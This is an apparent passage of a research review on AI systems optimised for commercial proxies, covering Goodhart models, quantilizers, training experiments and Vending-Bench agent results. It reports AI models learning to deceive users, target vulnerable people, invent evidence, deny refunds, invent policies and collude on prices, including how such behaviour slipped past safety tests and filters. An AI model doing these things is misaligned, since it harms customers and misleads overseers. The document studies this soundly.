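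With fat tails the top few strategies are far apart, and a small edge seldom changes their order. A fixed bonus for unethical strategies makes no difference in the limit. What matters is whether their returns are more spread out. If the spread is larger by a factor of 1 + γ, the ratio approaches

(1 + γ)^ν

where ν, the tail index, is lower for fatter tails. Suppose that 5% of strategies are unethical, γ is 0.5 and ν is 7. The ratio is 1.5^7, or about 17. A random draw has odds of 0.05 to 0.95, which is 0.053. Multiplying by 17 gives odds of 0.90, and a chance of 0.90 / 1.90, or 47%. If γ is only 0.05, the ratio is 1.4 and the chance is about 7%.

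Real lists are finite, so Beale and colleagues also simulated lists of 10,000 strategies, a tenth of them unethical, using both a bell curve and a distribution with somewhat fatter tails (ν = 12). The table shows the chance that the top strategy is unethical and the average share of unethical strategies among the top 200.

| Advantage of unethical strategies | Bell curve: top strategy | Bell curve: top 200 | Fatter tails: top strategy | Fatter tails: top 200 |
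|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Average higher by 0.5 | 41% | 26% | 20% | 21% |
| Spread wider by 20% | 54% | 20% | 34% | 18% |
| Both | 87% | 39% | 50% | 32% |

For the fatter tails with only a wider spread, the limiting formula gives 50%, but the simulation gives 34%. Ten thousand strategies are evidently too few for the formula to be accurate, at least with that tail.

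The calculation assumes that each strategy's return is independent of the others and that the distributions of ethical and unethical returns differ only by the shift and the stretch. Independence is doubtful for prices, because charging $10.01 earns about the same as charging $10.00. A million such prices amount to far fewer separate strategies, which reduces the risk when tails are thin. The second assumption can understate the risk, because if unethical returns have the fatter tail, the strategy with the highest return on a long enough list is almost certain to be unethical.

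The definition is a bigger limitation for anyone concerned with customers. A practice that harms them but never leads to a fine or a boycott costs the company nothing, so it counts as ethical in the model. Beale and colleagues describe a company that fails to foresee its own punishment. That punishment can be large. They put the penalties on Western banks for misconduct at $276 billion, in cases too early for AI to have played a part. But the principle doesn't cover a profit-maximising system that correctly predicts it will never get caught.

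The paper draws one practical lesson that doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A compliance team that can't review every strategy should start with those the AI ranks highest, because they are the most likely to be used and, if the model is right, the most likely to be unethical.

### Harmless, useless or harmful

Tails matter for any proxy, not only for profit. Majka and El-Mhamdi, in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as a sum:

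proxy = goal + gap

These models represent optimisation as keeping only the options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. A high score may come from doing well on the goal, which is what the company wants, or from a large gap between the proxy and the goal, which is worthless.

When the goal and the gap between proxy and goal both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more, further optimisation is harmless because the average goal value among options that pass the proxy threshold keeps rising with the threshold. If the goal has a variance of 4, the gap has a variance of 1, and the two are independent, each extra point on the threshold eventually adds about 0.8 of a point to that average. Among the options that pass, however, the proxy gradually stops distinguishing better from worse, which is why Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign rather than saying that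 Goodhart's law is absent.

Optimising a proxy becomes useless when the gap between the proxy and the goal is independent of the goal and has fat tails, while the goal has thin tails. An extremely high proxy score is then almost always due to an extreme gap, so raising the threshold selects for larger gaps and the goal stops improving. If both the gap and the goal have fat tails, the result depends on which tail is fatter.

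Maximising the proxy can become harmful when the size of the gap between proxy and goal depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the worst options tend to have the largest gaps, much as the emptiest videos may have the most misleading thumbnails. The goal averages 1 across all options, but with one choice of settings (a tail index of 3 and a smallest gap of 1), it averages only about 0.0025 among options with a proxy score above 20. In this construction, a thinner tail on the gap makes the goal fall faster, whereas the independent case would suggest the opposite. One therefore has to know both how often a metric is badly wrong and what kind of product or message it is wrong about.

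El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how selective a company can safely be. Suppose the proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal across all options, which would be excellent for any measure of customer welfare. If the gap between proxy and goal has fat tails, they suggest selecting no less than the top 14% of options. If everything follows bell curves, their rough formula implies that the company could safely select the best option in about 50 billion. With fat tails and a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about half of all options, and a company would need a correlation of 0.99995 to select the top 1% safely. These are rules of thumb for idealised distributions, but they show that the safe limit depends heavily on the shape of the distributions as well as on the correlation.

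Chatbot training penalises the system for straying from the original model, but this penalty may not keep it away from the extremes. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a result by Kwa and colleagues (2024) showing that, if the scores have fat tails, the model can always behave in some way that earns an arbitrarily high score at a low penalty while doing poorly on the true goal. As with the railway, this shows that such behaviour is possible, but not whether training would produce it.

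### Quantilizers: choosing something good instead of the best

If problems are concentrated among the options that score highest on the proxy, one response is to avoid always choosing the top option. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the choices people ordinarily make in the same job. It ranks those choices by the proxy, then picks one at random from the best fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates people. As q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser limited to things people might do.

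The guarantee follows from counting. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws from a tenth of ordinary choices, so it makes any given choice at most ten times as often as people do. Suppose that 5% of ordinary choices are harmful. In the worst case, all of them score well enough to fall in the top tenth, where they make up half of the total:

risk of harm ≤ 0.05 / q

Unlike most other safeguards, the limit holds even if nobody knows which choices are harmful, but it reduces performance. The next table assumes 1,000 ordinary choices whose proxy scores follow a bell curve, and gives the average result in standard deviations above the average choice.

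| Rule for choosing | Highest possible risk of harm | Average proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate people (q = 1) | 5% | 0 |
| q = 0.5 | 10% | 0.80 |
| q = 0.2 | 25% | 1.40 |
| q = 0.1 | 50% | 1.75 |
| q = 0.05 | 100% | 2.06 |
| Always take the best of the 1,000 | 100% | 3.24 |

If 5% of ordinary choices are seriously harmful, a company that sets q = 0.1 gives up nearly half of the gain that a maximiser would bring, and is guaranteed only that the risk of serious harm is at most 50%. To lower that limit to 10%, it has to give up three quarters of the gain. This is a poor trade-off. It looks much better if only one in 10,000 ordinary choices is seriously harmful, since q = 0.1 then keeps the risk to at most one in 1,000.

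The guarantee describes the worst case, and typical results may be better. Beale and colleagues' simulation contains an example, because picking at random from the top 200 of 10,000 strategies is what a quantilizer with q = 0.02 would do. With a bell curve and both advantages, it would choose an unethical strategy 39% of the time, compared with 87% for a maximiser. The formal limit on that probability is uninformative here, because 0.1 / 0.02 is 5 and no probability exceeds 1. But where tails are fatter and unethical strategies have only a higher average, the quantilizer does no better than the maximiser (21% against 20%).

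In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilization on three simple computer games, each with a flawed proxy. A car had to get over a hill quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. A hopping robot had to move forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In a pinball game, the proxy was the ordinary score, but Carey wanted the system to earn it without using a known trick that traps the ball between two bumpers. He compared ordinary maximisers, quantilizers that learned from recordings of human play, and systems that imitated all the recordings.

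In all three games, the maximisers earned high proxy scores but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than systems that ignored the proxy. This is odd because one of those two, pinball, was the only game where the theoretical guarantee applies. Carey shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how far the proxy can understate a choice's true value. If the proxy can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only imitation has a guaranteed minimum.

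Results from three games, with five training runs per method, suggest that much of a quantilizer's safety comes from staying close to human behaviour, and that the proxy sometimes adds little beyond that. The evidence is too limited to show how a quantilizer would run a business.

For a company, the hardest part may be finding a trusted base distribution, a problem that *Embedded Agency* raises. An insurer could use its staff's past pricing decisions, but if the staff routinely overcharged elderly customers, the quantilizer would too, and could do so up to 1/q times as often. *Embedded Agency* also describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly. A sales team behind on its quarterly target would have a strong incentive to keep turning it.

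MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One reason to worry about repetition is that risk accumulates. If one ordinary choice in 1,000 is harmful and q is 0.1, a quantilizer's risk per decision is at most 1%. Over 100 independent decisions, which pricing software may make in a second, the chance of at least one harmful choice could reach 63%, compared with about 10% for people making the same number of decisions.

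### How large the gap is, and how hard systems push

Applying any of these models to a real product requires numbers that companies rarely have. In Beale and colleagues' formula, raising γ from 0.05 to 0.5 increased the chance of an unethical strategy from 7% to 47%, and estimating γ requires people to sort a sample of strategies into ethical and unethical by hand. Tails are even harder to estimate, because a company that has run 1,000 A/B tests has only ten results in the top 1%. To estimate the gap between the metric and the goal, it would also need to know how those ten versions affected customers' lives. Majka and El-Mhamdi list the study of tails in real metrics as future work.

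Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimisation turns harmful, and argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. The first claim seems right for most commercial metrics, but a company might still find the point as it optimises. Gao and colleagues could see where their results peaked because they kept a better measure out of the training and checked the results against it at each step. A firm could do something similar with an expensive measure of welfare, such as interviews with customers six months later, provided that it never made the interviews a target and that the harm developed slowly enough to be reversed.

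Optimisation pressure is just as hard to measure. The models assume that the system maximises its proxy, but Maier and colleagues point out that trained systems never fully satisfy the objective their developers give them, because models, data and computing time are all finite. This shortfall might spare customers the extreme outcomes in the tables above. It might also add errors, since a system that has learned its objective imperfectly can behave unpredictably in situations unlike its training. The number of options a system considers is not a reliable measure of the pressure either. A pricing tool that compares a million nearly identical prices may apply less pressure than a chatbot whose training tried a thousand different ways of talking to people.

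## Experiments that train language models on simulated ratings, sales and votes

Researchers test whether ordinary training would produce the harmful behaviour that these mathematical models allow by training a well-behaved language model on a commercial score and comparing its behaviour before and after. A second language model usually simulates the customers, which costs little and puts nobody at risk, but means that the researchers at least partly decide what the customers reward.

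### Thumbs-up from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. In each round, the chatbot talked with simulated users in scenarios that another model had written, and a language model playing the user rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the chatbot to give more answers like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second. They repeated the process with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising. Nobody instructed the chatbot to manipulate anyone, and it could find new tactics only through random variation in its answers.

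The researchers built four settings. In the therapy setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as gamble or steal, and rated the chatbot higher when it supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them. One simulated pharmacist proposed selling the pharmacy's medicine to pay for lottery tickets, and the trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to hide it.

In the booking setting, the chatbot used a booking tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the error. They tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.

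Users in the advice setting were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. In the simulation, those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. In the politics setting, it learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme, though it had often agreed with them before training too.

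Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Google's Gemma-2 models showed the same pattern. The largest of them has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with Llama's 8 billion.

### Singling out 2% of users

Williams and colleagues split the simulated patients into two groups, because it is implausible that everyone in a therapy-like conversation would reward bad advice. Patients whose background notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded encouragement, while those described as independent rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of patients were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else.

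To see why such a small group is enough, suppose that vulnerable users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and sound advice 8.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 7.94 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for the vulnerable 2%, sound advice for the rest | 8.02 |

If the chatbot couldn't tell the groups apart, encouragement would sharply lower its average rating. Because it can, targeting earns the highest rating of the three strategies, but raises the average by only 0.08 points.

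The background notes made the vulnerable patients easy to spot, so the researchers tried other cues, this time with equal numbers in each group. In one version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could only tell them apart as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. In another version, the groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to encourage harm in users who liked red. It evidently doesn't need a concept of vulnerability, because it can use any detail that predicts the rating.

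Williams and colleagues also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. In that reasoning, the chatbot almost always described its harmful advice as good for the user, even when the advice was to take methamphetamine. This is weak evidence about intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer.

### Why the remedies and the tests fell short

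The first remedy was to mix published safety examples into every round of training. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly fell, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. But the chatbot scored better on standard safety tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have believed the remedy had worked.

The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot was trained on them. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter missed many of these conversations, although the researchers had told GPT-4o-mini that users couldn't see the errors. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour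 from the borderline ones that remained. In effect, the filter changed the proxy from a high rating to a high rating in a conversation that GPT-4o-mini would accept, and the chatbot learned to exploit that proxy too.

Standard tests for sycophancy might attach a user's guess to a quiz question, or ask for comments on a poem the user claims to have written. The trained chatbots often did no worse on these tests than the original, and when only 2% of patients were vulnerable, there was no difference. This is probably because the tests contain no gullible patients or failed bookings to set off the behaviour. Williams and colleagues recommend checking conversations of the kind used in training, which usually only the company can do.

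### How realistic is the feedback?

An obvious objection is that the chatbot exploited a weakness the researchers had written into the simulated users. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the simulation are unrealistic, including the booking tool that always fails and the risky choices that turn out well. They reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does, and that a small minority of exploitable users is enough to produce it. They expect such a minority to exist because some people prefer agreement to criticism, many rate an answer before its consequences appear, and users can't see everything a chatbot does on their behalf.

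The reply is convincing evidence that this can happen, but weaker evidence about real products. The 2% result comes only from the therapy setting, and the simulated patients rewarded bad advice consistently. Real users rarely click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and they do so for many reasons, which might make a small group harder to learn from.

Williams and colleagues didn't test real people, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. As support, they cited a human study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which people had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Wen and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback had made models better at convincing people but no better at the task.

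That support is now much weaker. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll (who had co-led the chatbot study) re-examined the work in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). In one task, the model answered questions about a story, but the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the answer. The reward model received none of the story. Under those conditions a model can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

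With full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When the team shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy was little better than chance, though it did not fall as the score rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on the details of the set-up. Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, since human evaluators rarely have time to read everything. The replication covered one of the study's three settings and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. The ICLR Blogposts article also acknowledges that training on users' reactions, rather than paid evaluators', creates an incentive to mislead and has done so in real products.

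### Competing for buyers, voters and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) gave models the more openly commercial objective of beating a competitor. (The title is their term for competitive success at the expense of honesty and safety.) A model wrote two sales pitches for a real Amazon product, two campaign statements for a real candidate or two social media posts about a real news story. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated people with different biographies, who commented on each pair and chose the one they would buy, vote for or like. El and Zou prompted the writing model to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

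El and Zou used two methods to train two models of about 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model to imitate whichever message most of the audience had preferred. Text feedback also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then tested the models on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to check the messages for problems.

The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The 6.3% increase in sales means the trained model's pitch won 56.3% of contests against the untrained model's, where 50% would be a tie. The sales and election pairs each combine the gain from one training run with the harm from another. The table shows the gain and harm from the same run together.

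| Task and training run | Contests won | Problem messages before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales: Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Sales: Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Election disinformation: Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
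| Election disinformation: Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media disinformation: Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media disinformation: Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is about three more pitches in 1,024, which is too few to mean much. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times. It flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the untrained model's pitches, and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the trained model's. The 188.6% rise is much more reliable, because it is an increase from about 17 posts to 49 and the three checks differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

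El and Zou counted any figure in a message that didn't appear in the source as "disinformation", which is a strong word for it. One post made a real error by giving the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article's figure was at least 78, but a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere would also count. The sales measure is closer to ordinary deception. For example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't specify a material.

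The harm clearly fell in one case, where Llama's social media posts became more popular after training and contained fewer invented figures. El and Zou also repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biographies. Populist language and misleading sales pitches still increased on average, but election disinformation stayed about the same and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%. The harm therefore depends on what a particular audience likes.

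To test the persuasion on people, El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of Llama's sales pitches. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), almost exactly the simulated result. The statistical test overstates the certainty of this result because it treated all 925 choices as independent, although each participant made many of them. The experiment also tested only whether the pitches were persuasive, not whether they misled anyone.

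El and Zou's before-and-after design leaves open another explanation, because further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training whatever the new objective is. They did not train a comparison model on randomly chosen messages to test for this. Qwen's sales pitches are a reason to take this explanation seriously, because misleading claims rose by more than half while sales barely changed. The chatbot study is less open to it, because a single trained chatbot treated users differently depending on what they rewarded.

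### Bargaining for profit

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, used profit itself as the score. A buyer and a seller, both language models, haggled over goods such as a kilogram of rice for up to six rounds. In each round they exchanged messages and named prices, and if the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. There was always a price that benefited both. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its share of the gains from trade, with no reward for deception. Another model rated its honesty from 0 to 4.

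Training made the model negotiate better but less honestly. Its honesty score fell by 0.35 points when it trained as a buyer and by up to 0.72 when it trained as a seller. With one training method, the seller pushed the average price above the most the goods were worth to the untrained buyer, who therefore lost money. Several larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also scored well below the middle of the honesty scale without this training, so the profit objective strengthened language models' existing tendency to bargain dishonestly.

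When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model to bargain with itself as both buyer and seller, it demanded so much as a seller that it closed fewer deals. Total gains from trade fell by up to 14% of what was available.

### Training a prosecutor

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each record had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to detect. A Qwen3 model with 4 or 8 billion parameters played the prosecutor and made three arguments to a larger model playing a juror. The prosecutor's score was almost entirely the rise in the juror's stated probability of convicting.

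With a stubborn juror whose starting probability was 10%, the smaller model raised it by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 after. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also made up more claims when they tried to persuade someone to view a house or follow nutrition advice, although they had not been trained on either task.

In a separate analysis, Wei and colleagues found that appeals to logic, like invented claims and pressure, tended to go with larger shifts in the juror's belief. The score didn't distinguish between them. Some of the invented claims may not have been deliberate, because the models became worse during training at recognising their own false claims.

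To reduce the misconduct, Wei and colleagues first gave the prosecutor a list of acceptable and unacceptable tactics, which helped initially but had less effect as training continued. They then kept the list and subtracted 0.3 from the score for each kind of unacceptable tactic. The average number of such tactics fell by more than half, though the prosecutor also became much less persuasive than it had with the original score. Since the procedure and the trials were otherwise similar, this is good evidence that the objective, rather than further training itself, caused the misconduct.

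The deduction is a weighted penalty rather than a constraint, so a tactic that raised the probability of conviction by more than 30 points would still increase the reward. The deduction is also the same for inventing ten facts as for inventing one. The best results came from combining the penalty with honest example arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini. Teaching the models to spot invented evidence helped much less. They became almost perfect at spotting it but kept using about as many unacceptable tactics as before.

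All the models trained in these experiments are small by current standards. A more capable model might find subtler tactics, or it might win more often with honest arguments and have less to gain from inventing evidence. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 struck a similar balance between persuasion and honesty to their best small prosecutors, but they had not trained it to win convictions.

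## Simulated businesses run by AI agents told to maximise profit

A company can also tell a model to "maximise profits" in its system prompt and let it run part of the business as an agent, a system that uses tools and takes many steps by itself. Much of the public evidence on how models then behave comes from a simulated vending machine.

### How the vending test works

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make money. It looks for wholesalers online, negotiates with them by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The location costs $2 a day, and the business closes if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

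In the system prompt, Andon Labs makes profit the agent's main goal and tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" after a year. The company states the scoring rule plainly so that agents know exactly what to optimise. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it makes the task less like an ordinary job, where a manager who tells a shop assistant to sell more usually expects honesty without asking for it.

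Some of the simulated suppliers quote absurd prices or try to substitute different goods after a deal. Reliable suppliers may go out of business, and unhappy customers write in to demand refunds. Every refund lowers the agent's balance by the full amount, but the score does not measure whether the agent treated the customer fairly. The balance is therefore an incomplete proxy of the kind that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed.

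Vending-Bench Arena adds competition. Several agents run machines at the same location, and they can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each has its own score. In the July 2026 games, the agents knew that their rivals were AI models but saw only human names for them. They could also write to a management address, but the reply was always that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and management never intervened.

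Solo and Arena balances are not comparable, because an agent's Arena balance depends on how many sales its rivals take from it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents a record balance of $11,182 as the result of a competition, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 earned that sum in a solo run. According to TechFeed, it finished the Arena with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

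None of these models is close to the highest possible score. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which led the solo ranking in September 2026, averaged $15,515, about a quarter of that.

### The Harvard study

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School used the simulation to compare 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2. They neither told the agents to break rules nor forbade it. In some runs an agent worked alone, and in others four agents shared a market.

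The misconduct they found, as the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes it, fell mostly on customers. Agents refused refunds by claiming that a defect was normal product variation, or cited company policies that did not exist. In the shared markets some agents fixed prices. Three of them formed a cartel that they named the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one member found another selling below the agreed price and called it a "declaration of war". (Pricing software in real markets may keep prices high without any such emails.)

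Soltes says the agents did these things deliberately to maximise profit. The evidence is their written reasoning, which is as uncertain a guide here as in Williams and colleagues' chatbot study. Language models also make up facts when they have nothing to gain, so the invented policies could be innocent errors. But innocent errors would sometimes favour the customer, so counting how many of the policies favoured the customer and how many favoured the business would help test the claim.

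Soltes and Jung also charged agents for the tokens (small units of text) they read and wrote, so thinking cost money. In the logs, agents went from deciding refunds carefully to dismissing most requests, often without any review.

Ignoring refund requests saves the agent money. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 customers a year each ask for $3 back and that considering a request costs 10 cents. An agent that considers every request and pays half of them spends $320. If it considers them all and pays none, it spends $20, and if it ignores them, it spends nothing. The fee applied to all thinking, but thinking about a refund, unlike thinking about a supplier's offer, can't raise the balance, so the savings came at the customers' expense.

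Real companies pay for tokens too. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), token fees for one simulated year range from $104 for GPT-6 Sol to $810 for GPT-6 Astra. A firm that asked its agent to keep these fees down might not expect the request to affect refunds.

It is unclear who would then be responsible. Soltes suggests the simplest answer may be the manager who oversees the agent. But if the manager has to check every decision, much of the saving that made the agent attractive is lost.

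### Whether misconduct made money

Andon Labs tested new models throughout 2026 with the same basic instruction. If cheating were the main way to earn more, the models that cheated most should have finished with the most money.

The first results of the year fitted that idea. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 set a solo record of $8,018, above the $5,478 that Google's Gemini 3 had earned, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It also misled suppliers, avoided paying refunds and took part in a price cartel in the Arena.

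In April, Claude Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds in the Arena but lost to GPT-5.5, which used no such tactics. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) takes its account of GPT-5.5's win from Sam Altman, whose company makes the model, but Andon Labs also found that the prices GPT-5.5 quoted to suppliers were real. When the models played alone, however, Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 and GPT-5.5 averaged $7,524. An honest agent can evidently win, but these results don't show that honesty is more profitable.

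Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the lies or attempts to control rivals seen in earlier Claude models, though Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices sometimes. In one case it agreed to a cartel and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. It also earned much less than Opus 4.7, which at first seemed to suggest that good behaviour reduces profit.

Most of Opus 4.8's losses had little to do with scruples. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for a supplier's "membership". It often left the machine nearly empty, and in the Arena it kept its cola priced far above its rivals' even after sales had stopped. The only weakness that honesty might explain is its haggling, because an agent that won't invent a competing offer has less to bargain with. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half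 the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

Claude Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 in June and still lost to it in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in the five Arena games. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about a cheaper competitor and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices.

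The same post also includes results from Andon Labs' internal business simulations, which are separate from the Arena. In these, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With only 12 runs per model, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to form cartels. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but a larger share of its emails were about coordination.

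### Broken truces and unpaid refunds

In the most widely reported result, from July, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals across the Arena games. GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. These counts partly reflect how often each model negotiated, since an agent that makes more agreements has more to break.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol broke a pricing deal that it had proposed. All three agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol suggested that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but did not report it, and also lowered its price to $2.14. Sol then asked management to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

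A price cut of one cent was enough to make undercutting profitable. Each bottle earns 65 cents at $2.15 and 64 cents at $2.14, so if customers choose the cheapest machine, the undercutting agent loses about 1.5% of its margin and gains nearly all of its rivals' sales. Breaking the truce was dishonest towards the other agents, but it helped the customers, who would have paid more if everyone had kept the agreement. A count of broken truces therefore measures bad faith between competitors, while estimating the harm to customers would require knowing how long prices stayed high.

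Unpaid refunds are a clearer case of harm to customers. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. The difference is about $108 a game, or roughly 1.5% of Opus 5's final balance. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens and carried no clear penalty. A small gain in score was enough to lead to this behaviour, as it was for the chatbot that learned to mislead 2% of its users.

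Results from September make the link between misconduct and profit look even weaker. The table gives the solo averages, with Arena results in a separate column. The Arena results come from games against different rivals, so they can be compared only within the same month.

| Model | Average solo balance | Arena result | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – | Never lied |
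| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530, first of three (September) | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | About $7,000, second of three (July) | Invented quotes, joined or proposed cartels in all six games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lost to GPT-5.5 (April) | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930, third of three (September) | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
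| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | About $7,400, first of three (July) | Proposed a price floor and undercut it, paid refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094, second of three (September) | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, never colluded |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | – | Misled suppliers, avoided refunds, joined a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Beat Opus 4.7 (April) | Quoted real prices, never colluded |

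The model that ended with the most money never lied, although the runner-up did. Grok 4.7, made by Elon Musk's xAI, misbehaved in more ways than the two models it competed with in September and came last in the Arena, though only $164 behind Opus 5.5. The ranking mostly seems to reflect business skill. Andon Labs notes that the best models work steadily throughout the year and find good prices by negotiating persistently or looking for better suppliers.

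Lying can still be useful. Andon Labs describes a run in which Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 for a soda. It told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had failed to get from the first, and the second supplier matched it. In another run, it lowered the prices it had really paid by about 21% and presented the results as a former distributor's price list. To find out how much such lies earn over a year, researchers would have to run the same model with and without them, because different models vary in ability as well as honesty.

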